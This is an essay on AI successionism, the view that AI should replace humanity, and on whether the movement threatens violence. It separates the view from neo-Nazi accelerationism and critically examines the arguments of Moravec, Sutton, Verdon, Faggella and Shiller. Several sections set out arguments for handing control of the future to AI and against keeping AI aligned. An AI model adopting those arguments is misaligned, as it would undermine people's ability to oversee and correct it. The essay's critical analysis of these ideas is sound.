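# Movements that want AI to replace humanity, and whether they threaten violence

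## What does it mean to want AI to replace humanity, and how does this differ from other accelerationism?

AI successionism is the view that artificial intelligence should succeed humans as the leading form of intelligence, even if humans die out. Some technologists and writers have publicly argued for it. Because the view accepts the end of humanity, it raises the question of whether its supporters threaten violence. Confusing terminology makes that question harder to answer. Some people who want AI developed quickly call themselves accelerationists, as do neo-Nazis who commit terrorism to bring down society, though the two groups have little else in common.

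A successionist would consider the future good even if humans went extinct, provided that the right kind of AI came afterwards, but need not want anyone to die. Predicting that AI will replace humans does not make someone a successionist, since many people predict this as a warning.

### Extinction, transformation and AI rule

People discussing "replacement" often conflate three outcomes: humans disappear and AI remains, humans turn themselves into something else, or humans live on under AI rule.

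If humans disappear and AI remains, AI has replaced humanity in the plainest sense. It makes no difference to the definition how the humans go. They might die in a war against machines, or have fewer and fewer children over several centuries until nobody is left. (It makes a great deal of difference to everything else, including whether anyone has committed a crime.)

Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to transform themselves, for example by merging with machines. This does not count as replacement so long as the people who change still exist afterwards in some form. The boundary is blurry, because philosophers disagree about whether a person survives if a computer runs a copy of their mind and their original body dies. A rough test is to ask supporters about a future full of brilliant machines that no human had ever become or merged with. A transhumanist would normally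 call that future a failure, while a successionist could call it a success.

A handover gives an AI ultimate control over humanity's future, though humans may go on living, and support for this is called "handoverism". Here AI replaces humanity as the ruler but not as a species. Someone who wants an AI in charge because it would take better care of people is not a successionist, since extinction would defeat that purpose. A supporter of handover becomes a successionist if they would leave the AI in charge even if it later let humanity end. The writer and entrepreneur Daniel Faggella uses the phrase "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and valuable that one would prefer it, not humanity, to determine the future. His phrase could fit either view, because it doesn't specify whether humans survive.

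Pro-extinctionism is a wider term, covering any view that the end of the human species would be good, whether or not anything succeeds it. Efilism, for example, holds that all sentient life should end because life contains suffering. An efilist has no reason to welcome machines that can feel, since those machines could suffer too. So an attack by an efilist would not be evidence about whether successionists are violent, although both can contemplate a world without people.

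### The philosophers' accelerationism

Roger Zelazny used the word "accelerationism" in his 1967 novel *Lord of Light*, but the idea that philosophers later attached to it comes from France. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari described capitalism as a force that keeps dissolving fixed roles and customs, which they called deterritorialization. For example, custom once tied sex to marriage and food to sustenance, but markets turn both into goods for sale, and these goods create new desires. The dissolution is never complete, because capitalism ties down whatever it frees from custom by making it a commodity. Deleuze and Guattari considered whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market, then suggested that they instead go further with the market's own movement and, in a phrase they credited to Nietzsche, "accelerate the process".

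In the 1990s, some staff and students at the University of Warwick, in England, took this up. They formed the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, whose leading figure was the philosopher Nick Land, and mixed French theory with cyberpunk fiction and jungle music. The idea of AI replacing humanity entered accelerationism with this group. They imagined that capitalism would keep revolutionizing itself until it reached a technological singularity, a point at which machine intelligence escapes human control. AI would then surpass humanity and eliminate it.

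Land is an odd source for a political program, though. Mark Fisher, who belonged to the Warwick group, later described its outlook as an "exuberant anti-politics" that celebrated the irrelevance of human agency. If capital is already building humanity's successor by itself, nobody has to fight for it. Land became more political after the group dissolved. He moved to China and took part in the Dark Enlightenment, or neoreaction, a movement that rejects equality and democracy. He favored states run by a chief executive as a way to bring the singularity closer.

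The label "accelerationism" came from a critic, Benjamin Noys, who used it in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010) for the French thinkers who had embraced the destructive side of capitalist growth. Others adopted it anyway, including Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who argued for a left-wing version that would take over capitalism's technology and use it to move beyond capitalism. They were very interested in automating work, but they did not aim to replace humanity.

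Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Adherents of e/acc want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible, partly so that civilization can climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they use. Only some adherents are successionists, who want AI to replace humans, while others expect AI to solve human problems.

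### The neo-Nazi accelerationism

Militant accelerationism is a mainly neo-Nazi doctrine that uses terrorism to hasten the collapse of society. It is not about AI, and its ideas are decades older than its name. In the 1970s Joseph Tommasi, an American neo-Nazi, founded the National Socialist Liberation Front on the premise that his cause would never win over the public and that its followers should use terror instead. Tommasi died in a shooting about a year later, and James Mason took over. Mason wrote the group's newsletter, *Siege*, which became a book in the 1990s. In it he argued for sabotage, mass killing and the assassination of prominent people to destroy a society he saw as a front for Jewish power.

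*Siege* gained its largest following in the 2010s, when members of the web forum Iron March and of Atomwaffen Division, a neo-Nazi group with ties to several murders, republished and promoted it. People began calling its doctrine "accelerationism" only then. Several analysts think the word came through Land, because neoreactionaries and the alt-right mixed in the same online communities. That is plausible, but sharing the word doesn't mean that Mason's doctrine includes Land's ideas about machines.

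Followers of this doctrine have committed mass murder. The gunman who murdered 51 people at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 devoted a section of his manifesto to accelerationism as a tactic and urged readers to inflame every conflict in society. Later mass murderers copied him. In November 2026 the monitoring group Global Project Against Hate and Extremism reported in *A New Wave of Neo-Nazi Accelerationism is Rising* that new groups modeled on Atomwaffen were forming international alliances. Some of them circulate guides to murder and require recruits to commit violence. The report cites arrests in Poland and Ukraine.

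American officials also use "accelerationist" for people who don't clearly belong to either line. In a court filing, the Department of Justice attributes "accelerationist goals" to 764, an online network that exploits children. Those goals are social unrest and the downfall of the current world order, including the US government.

Land and Mason both gave up on repairing liberal society and preferred to speed up a destructive process rather than resist it. This description fits e/acc poorly, because its adherents mostly like the market economy and want to expand it faster.

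The two lines of accelerationism have very different aims and enemies. Militant accelerationists want a white ethnostate to replace existing society after it collapses, while a successionist's future may have no humans of any race. Militant accelerationists hate Jews, people who are not white, and the state, which they believe serves those groups. Supporters of e/acc mainly quarrel with people who want to slow technology down.

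Militant accelerationists and successionists differ most sharply over means. Violence defines the militant doctrine, and its followers are particularly interested in attacking the power grid because so much else depends on it, including data centers. Anyone who wants AI to inherit the world needs chip factories, electricity and a working economy until the AI is built, so a successful campaign of militant accelerationism would wreck the successionist project too.

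### The alleged plot against UFC Freedom 250

An alleged terrorist plot in the summer of 2026 shows how easily people confuse the two meanings. On June 10 a mother in Danville, Ohio, called the police about her 19-year-old son, Tycen Proper, who had been buying guns and talking to strangers online. FBI agent Mercedes Smith (2026) writes in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint* that Proper then told investigators he and others had planned to attack UFC Freedom 250, a cage-fighting show on the White House lawn on June 14, with explosive drones and snipers. The attack was supposed to "jumpstart" a revolution.

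On July 9 a grand jury indicted eight men for conspiring to support terrorists and to commit murder. The Department of Justice's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies* (2026) lists President Trump, the vice president, the prime minister of Israel and Elon Musk among the alleged targets, and notes that all eight defendants are presumed innocent. Proper and one other defendant pleaded not guilty a week later, and the judge set their trial for September 14, according to AP's *2 charged in plot to attack the White House UFC event* (2026). The court record at that point did not show clearly how close the men had come to being able to carry out an attack.

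The word "accelerationist" appeared in the news within two days of the event. *White House Freedom 250 plot involved up to 12 suspects across US*, a New York Post story (Marino and Christenson, 2026), cited unnamed federal law enforcement sources who said the suspects held an "accelerationist" ideology and hoped to bring down American capitalism. The story called this ideology far-right and also ascribed it to the attackers of a San Diego mosque. Paul Eckloff, a former Secret Service agent, used the same label on television.

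Denyse O'Leary, who writes for the technology site Mind Matters, placed two unrelated kinds of accelerationists in one movement. She had just published a piece on those who believe that AI will take over and that humans have no future. In *Accelerationists Fingered in White House Drone Attack Plot* (2026), she recognized that the suspects were not AI accelerationists, but called them "a different fragment of the movement". She then suggested that accelerationists' aims are probably incoherent. They do look incoherent if one combines the aims of unrelated groups.

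According to Smith, Proper said that members of the group thought the United States needed tearing down so that they could rebuild it. Some were allegedly angry that people with ties to Jeffrey Epstein, the late sex offender, might be governing the country. They allegedly picked out members of Congress who had taken money from pro-Israel donors, and wrote of hating "billionaires" and "capitalist elites". In a companion affidavit, the FBI agent Mark Prator reports that a California defendant described the US government as the tool of an elite that sacrifices and eats infants. Prator says the man also blamed Jews and Israel for a war with Iran, and said the aim was to create enough chaos to overthrow the government.

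Some of this resembles militant accelerationism, including the antisemitism and the hope that one spectacular attack would set off a collapse. A third affidavit, by the agent Andrew Brown, adds that a Missouri defendant talked about hitting the power grid with drones. But the same man wanted a target whose death "both sides would celebrate", meaning Democrats and Republicans, which is nearly the opposite of Tommasi's premise that the public is a lost cause. The agents also don't mention a white ethnostate among the aims they describe. *The Drone-Bomb Plot on the UFC's White House Event Wasn't an Anomaly* (2026) reports that Fisher-Birch, an extremism researcher, saw "a mix of narratives" and said the plot lacked some hallmarks of an accelerationist one, which seems the better reading of the documents.

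The motives that the agents describe do not include AI succession. Technology comes up only once, when Proper's mother recalled that the group was angry about data centers using up communities' water. If anything, that complaint is closer to anti-tech extremism (support for violence against technology, its makers or its infrastructure), whose motive is the opposite of successionism's. But it is weak evidence for classifying the plot as anti-tech extremism, because the data centers were just one of the grievances she listed, and nothing in the affidavits ties the choice of Musk as a target to his work on AI.

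### What counts as violence, as the movement and as a threat

Violence here means physical attacks on people or property, including setting fire to an empty office, and plots or credible threats to carry out such attacks. It does not include merely saying that human extinction would be good.

Building a dangerous AI does not count as violence here either, although someone who believes that AI may kill everyone could fairly object that the laboratory is building a weapon. Many people who build advanced AI want humanity to survive, so building it does not show that someone wants humanity gone. It also requires different remedies from a bomb plot and should be assessed separately. But releasing an AI in order to kill people would be violence in the ordinary sense, and if the purpose was to kill everyone, it would be existential terrorism, which is an attempt by a non-state actor to destroy humanity.

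Deciding who belongs to the movement is harder, because people can hold the view without joining anything. Before blaming successionism for an attack, it seems reasonable to require that the attacker had expressed the view that AI ought to succeed humans even if humans die out, and that this view was part of the reason for the attack. Posting "e/acc" in a social media profile meets neither condition. Press labels are not enough either. For example, journalists have described the Zizians, a small group around Jack "Ziz" LaSota with links to several killings in the United States, both as for AI and as against it.

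The best evidence of motive is what a suspect wrote or said before the act, followed by sworn statements and testimony that a court can test. Claims from anonymous officials are much weaker evidence. An explicit call for violence from someone with a following would be a warning sign even if nobody had acted on it. An essay that welcomes extinction is weaker evidence of a threat because it shows what its author values, not what the author would do, though a lone reader could take the argument further than its writer did. The absence of attacks is weaker evidence of safety for a small movement than for a large one, since a few hundred people could go many years without an attack even if each were far more dangerous than the average citizen.

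## What are the arguments for replacing humans, and do they hold?

Successionists rarely argue from dislike of people. Many of their opponents would accept most of their premises: humans have no special status in evolution, future lives matter, and a mind's worth shouldn't depend on what it is made of. Hans Moravec, Richard Sutton and Guillaume Verdon begin with a prediction about where evolution or physics is heading. Daniel Faggella and Derek Shiller begin with a claim about what is valuable, as do people who compare favoring humans to racism. A prediction supports replacing humans only when combined with a premise about value, and the people who predict succession tend to add that premise very quickly.

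### Machines as humanity's children

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the movement a lasting image of machines taking over from DNA. He argues that humans have two inheritances, their genes and their culture, which is everything people have learned and stored in brains, libraries and computers. Culture changes much faster than genes do, but it still needs human bodies to keep it going. Moravec argues that once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture will no longer need them, DNA will have lost an evolutionary race, and humanity's "artificial progeny" will take over. He calls this a genetic takeover, a phrase he borrowed from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that clay crystals carried the first heredity on Earth until DNA displaced them.

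Texts differ on what happens to humans. Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991) uses the phrase "worthy successor" long before Faggella did, but it describes the machines moving into space and leaving Earth behind as a subsidized nature preserve. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he adds that taxes on automated companies would pay everyone a pension from birth, robots would have no vote, and anyone who wanted to become a machine without limits would have to give up legal standing as a human and leave the planet. This is a strange sort of replacement, since humans would lose the rest of the galaxy but keep Earth, which he compared to Switzerland. He sounded blunter in person. Platt's *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for Wired, reports that Moravec expected the machines to make humans extinct in their present form and thought this the best thing anyone could hope for. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer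 scientist at MIT, called Moravec's *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

This argument depends mostly on calling the machines our children. Parents usually hope that their children will outdo them, and in *Robot* (1999) Moravec argues that we should hope the same of machines that grow from us, learn our skills and share our values. But people worry precisely that the machines won't share our values, and Moravec's own account of the long run supports that worry. Away from Earth, his machines redesign themselves as they please. The laws that people built into them stop constraining them, and any machine that fails to keep up with its neighbors is likely to be eaten for its materials. He expects decency to survive because a good reputation is useful when everyone lives for a very long time. That may be true among machines with something to trade, but it is less clear why any of them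 would need a reputation for decency toward pensioned humans on Earth. When Platt suggested that the scheme was unstable, Moravec agreed and replied that everything would depend on how people created it.

The metaphor also supports less than he wants, because having children doesn't make it good for the parents' kind to end. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher uses the same metaphor to support adding robotic offspring to the human family, rather than replacing humans. He argues that such offspring could make human lives more meaningful, partly because people would then know that human-like lives would continue after their own deaths.

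### From "inevitable" to "good"

Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning, the method of training machines by trial, error and reward. He set out his case for succession to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025. It has four steps:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
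2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented.

Patel accepted all four steps, which seems too generous. Countries have given up useful technologies without a world government, as when they agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though superintelligence would be much harder to give up. The link between intelligence and power is also looser than Sutton suggests. Among humans, the most intelligent people do not generally end up in charge. The link looks stronger between species, since chimpanzees now live where humans let them, and a superintelligence might have similar power over us. So the argument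 makes succession a serious possibility but not a certainty. Its conclusion also allows for a future of augmented humans, which would fulfill Sutton's prediction but disappoint a successionist, at least if the people who were augmented survived the change.

Sutton then takes what he calls the point of view of the universe. In his account, dust gathers into stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. He thinks this last change is momentous because living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand what they make and can therefore change it at will. This doesn't describe current AI very well, because engineers design the training process but only partly understand the networks it produces. In that respect, today's systems are closer to replicators than Sutton allows.

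None of this shows that succession would be good, and in the interview Sutton granted that it could go well or badly. Elsewhere he is less careful. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he expects superintelligent agents to be an "unalloyed good". In *The future of AI*, a talk at UCLA in February, Sutton (2026) moves from prediction to recommendation in a single sentence, reasoning that if AI is the inevitable next step in the universe's development, people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

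The philosopher David Hume complained in the eighteenth century about writers who move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Sutton's sentence is a clear case. Everyone now alive will die, and the sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable, yet few people conclude that they should take pride in either. The biologist T. H. Huxley, a longtime defender of Darwin, made the same point about evolution in 1893. He argued that ethical progress depends on combating the cosmic process, because survival in that process doesn't depend on who deserves to survive.

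A defender can fill the gap by saying why succession would be good. Sutton offered Patel two possible reasons: understanding intelligence would be a triumph for science and the humanities, and humanity's record is poor enough that he is open to change. Patel replied that a Russian who was fed up with the tsar in the 1900s would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer before supporting it. He also argued that kinship with our successors is not enough reason to give them power, since people would hardly hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because Nazis were human. Sutton answered that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, and that people should concentrate on local things such as their families. But building a superintelligence is not local, and if modesty about the future is a virtue, it is at least as strong a reason to avoid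 launching an irreversible change as to avoid resisting one.

Inevitability is also a poor reason to help bring succession about. If succession will happen whatever anyone does, nobody needs to work for it. If work could bring it forward by, say, twenty years, successionists would still need a separate reason to think that sooner is better. They could reply that some successor is certain but its character is still open, so people should try to make it a good one. This is sensible, and Moravec had something similar in mind when he wrote of guiding the hand of evolution. But many AI safety researchers give the same reason for their work, so it doesn't favor successionists.

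Sutton told Patel that any change should be voluntary, and he called this "a very important point". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because people can only volunteer for something they could have refused.

### What the physics permits

Verdon, a physicist, founded effective accelerationism under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he describes the movement as a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems, and has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Its founding text refers to following the will of the universe.

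Verdon's argument starts from the premise that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy and disperse it as heat. Life does this better than rock, and intelligent life does it better still because it can find and exploit new sources of energy. He infers that the universe favors intelligence, and concludes that people should build as much of it as they can, in whatever material works best.

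The physics behind this comes largely from Jeremy England, who published *Statistical Physics of Self-replication* in 2013, when he was at MIT. England started from the fact that, at the level of molecules, any process can in principle run backward. A bacterium could fall apart into exactly the nutrients it came from, but it is absurdly unlikely to. Physicists had already shown that the more lopsided the odds between a process and its reverse, the more entropy (roughly, disorder) the process must produce on average. England applied this to things that copy themselves and derived an inequality:

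$$\beta\,\Delta q + \Delta s_{\text{int}} \;\ge\; \ln\frac{g}{\delta}$$

Here $g$ is the rate at which the replicator makes copies, and $\delta$ is the rate at which copies decay back into raw materials. $\Delta q$ is the heat released in making one copy. Multiplying it by $\beta$, which is one divided by the temperature in energy units, puts the heat on the same scale as entropy. $\Delta s_{\text{int}}$ is the change in entropy inside the system as the copy forms. The left side is the total entropy produced by making one copy, and the right side is the minimum that total can be.

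Suppose a replicator copies itself once an hour and decays about once in a thousand hours. Then $g/\delta$ is 1,000, whose natural logarithm is about 6.9, so each copy must produce at least 6.9 units of entropy. If the replicator lasted a million hours, the minimum would double to 13.8. The faster a replicator multiplies and the longer it lasts, the more entropy it must produce, usually by giving off heat.

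This result is valid and does connect life to dissipation, but it sets only the minimum heat that growth must release, and releasing that much heat doesn't guarantee growth. An electric heater gives off a lot of heat without reproducing. The inequality also doesn't imply that a replicator that gives off more heat will outcompete one that gives off less. England estimates that the bacterium *E. coli* releases less than six times the minimum heat when it divides, and it has thrived by being efficient. The formula has no term for intelligence. England later proposed that matter driven by an outside source of energy can settle into arrangements that were good at absorbing and dissipating that energy along the way. This hypothesis, which he called dissipative adaptation, applies to certain driven systems and is far from a general law that favors intelligent life over simpler life.

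Even if there were such a law, we couldn't infer from it what anyone should do, for Hume's reason, and treating dissipation as a goal leads to silly results. Painting the Sahara black would serve that goal, because dark surfaces absorb more sunlight than pale ones and turn it into heat. Vox notes that Verdon's company aims to build the world's most efficient computers, but an efficient computer gives off less heat for each calculation. He could answer that more efficient computing leads people to do so much more of it that total energy use rises. That may well be true, but then the case for AI would rest on how much computing people want rather than on the law.

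A more careful version of Verdon's argument is that selection favors civilizations that grow and capture more energy, so they will outlast those that don't. That is plausible in some circumstances. It gives people who want their civilization to last a reason to keep it from stagnating, but no reason to want a different civilization to replace it.

### Horseshoe crabs and worthier minds

Faggella argues directly about value, without relying on a law of physics. He asks people to imagine horseshoe crabs deciding, hundreds of millions of years ago, that nothing should ever surpass a horseshoe crab. If they had succeeded, there would have been no music or mathematics, and most people feel that the crabs would have been wrong. He suggests that humans who insist on staying in charge forever are making the same mistake.

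At a symposium in New York in 2025, he expressed the same idea by comparing consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that happens to carry it. If the flame is what matters and AI could carry it much further, he asked, why not let AI do so? The argument has three premises: value lies in something that humans carry but are not identical with, AI could have far more of it, and what has more value should shape the future.

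Not every AI would qualify as a worthy successor. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition of one as an entity with more capability, intelligence and ability to survive, and "(subsequently) moral value", than all of humanity. He says such an entity must have both consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, the power to keep developing new abilities and kinds of experience. He also accepts that some successions would be bad, and discussed which ones to avoid with the journalist Robert Wright (2026).

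The crab story does make it hard to deny that a species shouldn't assume it is the best thing that could exist. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has a similar thought experiment in which humans are aligned to the interests of ants. In one version the humans never develop science, and something valuable seems to be missing. Conitzer is careful not to argue for or against freeing AI on this basis.

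But horseshoe crabs are an awkward example, because they still exist. They are not our ancestors, and humans evolved without replacing them. If anything, their history suggests that new kinds of mind can appear while older creatures survive. It may also give older creatures a reason to be wary of new ones, since drug companies catch horseshoe crabs and bleed them for a substance that detects bacterial contamination.

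Asking humans whether it was good that evolution led to humans is also somewhat circular. We value music and mathematics, so we approve of the process that produced them. A successor would presumably approve of whatever had produced it, whether that successor was worthy or dreadful.

The word "subsequently" in Faggella's definition makes moral value follow from capability, intelligence and survival. People don't generally accept this inference among humans. A brilliant surgeon's pain doesn't count for more than a cleaner's, and if it did, the clever would be entitled to rule the rest. Consciousness is a much better candidate for what makes a being matter, but any conscious being has moral claims. It's unclear what being more conscious would mean, and it isn't obvious that it would entitle a being to everyone else's share of the world.

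Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, rejects the underlying idea that there is a cosmic purpose humans could be unfit to serve. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she complains that talk of "superhuman" machines erases what is most important about being human. Calling a machine superhuman because it beats people at a list of tasks assumes that those tasks are all there is to a person. The Vox article similarly argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans.

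This argument works well against the idea that humanity should pass the torch to AI. If there is no cosmic point of view, no one can rank species from it by how well they carry the torch. The argument is weaker as a defense of humanity, because a conscious AI would be someone too, and its life would be valuable to it. Humans and conscious AIs would then have competing claims, which they would need to settle fairly.

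A milder argument for giving AI control doesn't depend on that ranking. The research group Forethought argues that AIs could come to make much better decisions than humans, and that an AI which kept revising its values in response to careful philosophy might find value that humans would miss, while locking in today's human values could lose almost everything worth having. This argument supports only handing over control. Forethought itself discusses the problem that the truths such an AI discovered might look strange and bad to us. Humans would then have to decide whether the AI was wise or malfunctioning, after giving up the power to act on their decision.

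### Counting welfare

Shiller, a philosopher, makes the most rigorous case for replacement, and the only one here that openly recommends extinction. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, which appeared in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017, argues from four premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
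2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, irrational desires and aging.
3. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist. He calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
4. Resources are finite, and those that now support human lives could support artificial lives that go much better.

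He concludes that once such creatures are possible, humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave its resources to them. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation would be smaller than the last, or would have artificial children. He leaves open whether anyone has a duty to do this, and says only that it would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do.

An invented example shows why the numbers look so good. An island produces 1,000 units of energy a year. A human needs 10 units and has a life worth 60 out of 100, while a digital mind needs 1 unit and has a life worth 90.

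| Who gets the energy | Minds | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 100 | 6,000 |
| Digital minds only | 1,000 | 90,000 |
| 10 humans, the rest digital minds | 910 | 81,600 |

Replacing the humans with digital minds multiplies total welfare by fifteen. Most of the gain comes from digital minds needing fewer resources than humans, and only a little from their being happier. Keeping even ten humans lowers total welfare by 8,400 points.

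However, this result depends on both groups competing for the same island. If the machines can go into space, as Moravec expected, the total supply might be a million units. Giving all of it to digital minds would then yield 90 million points, while leaving all 100 humans on their island would yield 89,916,000, less than 0.1% lower. Someone who wants to maximize the total would still prefer the larger figure, but the sacrifice now looks out of proportion to the gain. The abundance that successionists generally predict therefore weakens the case for extinction.

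Shiller answers several objections, with mixed success. One is that struggle and imperfection make lives better. He replies that designers can give artificial creatures the right amount of both, including gambling problems if those help. Another is that medicine could perfect humans instead. He thinks that starting from scratch would probably be easier, and that human bodies would still need farmland. These replies are reasonable given his premises. A third objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. He suggests that a token number could go on living in small communities, but this concedes a lot, because humanity would then not be extinct.

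The main philosophical questions concern the Future Beneficence Principle, which Shiller supports by comparison with climate change. Almost everyone thinks it wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain, even though a different climate policy would lead different people to meet and have different children, so the people born into the ruined world would not have existed under that policy and could not have had better lives. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. If it is wrong to make the future worse under those conditions, he argues, there must be similar reasons to make it better. One can reject this argument by holding that we owe future generations very little, but he fairly points out that few philosophers want to go that far.

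There are more intermediate positions than he suggests. A person can agree that there is a reason to create happier beings and still think that other reasons outweigh it. The principle also applies only when the living would lose comparatively little. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that much of what people do would lose its point if they knew that humanity would end soon after them. It is hard to see why anyone would then start a cathedral or a fifty-year search for a cure. Shiller replies that the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company, and Danaher's argument about artificial offspring supports him. But this reply works only for people who can regard the machines as carrying on what they care about. For everyone else, extinction would be a very great loss even if nobody died early, so the principle doesn't apply.

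Shiller admits that readers may take his paper as a *reductio*, an argument showing that at least one of its own assumptions must be wrong. Most readers probably will, but they still have to say which assumption to give up.

### If the machines feel nothing

Many people would reject the assumption about consciousness. Shiller argues for it without claiming to prove it. He suggests that artificial parts could in principle do what neurons do, so a machine built from them would act as we do, and there would then be considerable pressure to think that it felt as we do. Moravec, talking to Platt, put the burden of proof on those who doubt machine consciousness. He asked how anyone could prove that a robot isn't conscious if it seems conscious and says that it is.

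A language model's descriptions of feelings are not enough to show that it has any. Such models learn from an enormous amount of text in which humans describe their feelings, so we would expect them to produce convincing descriptions either way. Being unable to prove that a machine lacks experience is a good reason to treat it with some care, but it doesn't justify letting humans, the only creatures known to discuss their experiences, die out in its favor.

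Even someone who doubts that digital minds are conscious could favor replacement if they strictly maximized expected welfare. On the island above, digital minds would produce 90,000 points if they were conscious and none if they weren't, while the humans would produce 6,000. A strict maximizer would therefore choose the digital minds once the chance of consciousness passed one in fifteen. Just above that threshold, this means accepting an almost 93 percent chance that nobody on the island feels anything. That looks like a sign that expected totals are the wrong guide to irreversible choices, though some will see the conclusion as brave. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the machines are conscious and miserable. If that were as likely as their being happy, and the misery as intense as the happiness, the expected benefit of creating them would be zero.

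Waiting is much better than either extreme. Holding off for a century would lose a century of digital happiness if the machines turn out to be conscious, but replacing humans with machines that turn out not to be conscious would leave no one to notice the mistake. As Shiller anticipated, though, someone who objects to replacement only because of doubts about consciousness will have no objection left if science ever removes those doubts.

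### Is favoring humans like racism?

In 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970 and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), both in defense of animals. A racist gives less weight to someone's interests because of their race, which has no bearing on how much those interests matter. The argument is that species is just another biological category, so it is equally arbitrary to give less weight to a being's suffering because it isn't human, whether that being is an animal or made of silicon.

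This is a strong argument against cruelty to conscious machines, but it falls well short of justifying replacement, because equal consideration doesn't require anyone to disappear. A person who stops being racist doesn't conclude that their own race should die out. To get from equality to replacement, one must also claim either that some beings count for more because they are cleverer or happier, or that only the total amount of good matters. The first claim brings back the kind of ranking that made racism objectionable, and the second supports replacement only if all of Shiller's other premises hold.

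Another defense is that some partiality toward humans is legitimate even if AIs matter just as much. Parents may feed their own children before a stranger's without thinking the stranger's children inferior. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude, after fair consideration, that the universe would be better off without us. He thought a human who sided with the aliens on those grounds would have misunderstood what ethics is, and that the proper question at that point is whose side you are on.

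That question understandably makes some people nervous, because racists ask it too. A defender of partiality has to explain why loyalty to one's species is acceptable when loyalty to one's race is not. Part of the answer is that people have nearly always used racial loyalty to deny others their rights, while the human partiality at issue is mostly a wish to go on existing. People are also connected to humanity through actual relationships, since each generation raises the next and hands things on to it. Successionists can reply that humans ten thousand years from now may be as alien to us as any machine, and that a future AI could have grown up among people and learned from them. This reply has some force. It suggests that partiality might one day extend to machines that really had shared our lives, but it is no reason to extend partiality to machines that merely outperform us.

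Partiality has limits. Feeding your own child first doesn't entitle you to rob the neighbors. The economist Robin Hanson, who took up Moravec's phrase in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), thinks that people who demand fully aligned AI have crossed that line, since such an AI would be "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". Moravec had fewer scruples and wrote in *The Age of Robots* that one could build a robot to enjoy its bondage. Giving a new mind certain wishes isn't the same as breaking the will of an existing one, and parents shape their children's wishes all the time. But a designer who creates a contented slave may still have done something wrong, and if AIs turn out to be conscious, Hanson's charge will need a better answer than that they don't mind. One answer is to not build such minds yet. Nobody has a right to be created, so not creating them wrongs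 no one, while creating them and then handing over everybody else's future would wrong people.

### The people already here

Even someone who accepted every premise so far would have to consider what the transition would do to the roughly eight billion people alive now. Most moral theories do not let a surgeon kill one patient to save five others with the organs. The patient's rights limit what anyone may do to bring about a better overall outcome, and rights of this kind also protect people alive now against the interests of beings who might exist later. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks human extinction would be good for reasons unrelated to AI, draws a moral distinction between killing people and letting the species die out because people choose not to have children. Shiller and Sutton both want a change that people would choose.

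However, universal consent would be very hard to get. Shiller accepts that people may have a right to natural children, and some people will certainly want them. Suppose that 99 percent of humanity chose to have no children while the remaining 1 percent doubled in number every 25 years. The population would return to its original size in less than 170 years. Humans would die out by choice only if practically everyone chose not to have children for generations, and such lasting agreement would probably be unprecedented. Successionists who require universal consent should therefore expect humans to survive, and any who expect humans to disappear should explain what would happen to the people who refused.

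A peaceful decline in population also doesn't show that people agreed to it. Machines that could use land and energy more profitably than people might bid up the price of both until most couples could no longer afford children. No one would have broken a law or used violence, and the birth statistics would look the same as if couples had chosen not to have children.

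## Who has argued for replacement in public, and how many agree?

Only a few people have argued in public that AI should succeed humans even if humans die out. Some are eminent, such as Sutton, who received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in March 2025. But critics also cite a remark at a party, a pause in an interview and a one-line post, which are much harder to interpret. Nobody has properly measured how many people agree with Sutton. Most of the numbers people quote are about handing control to AI, a different and more popular idea.

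### Statements from 2015 to 2026

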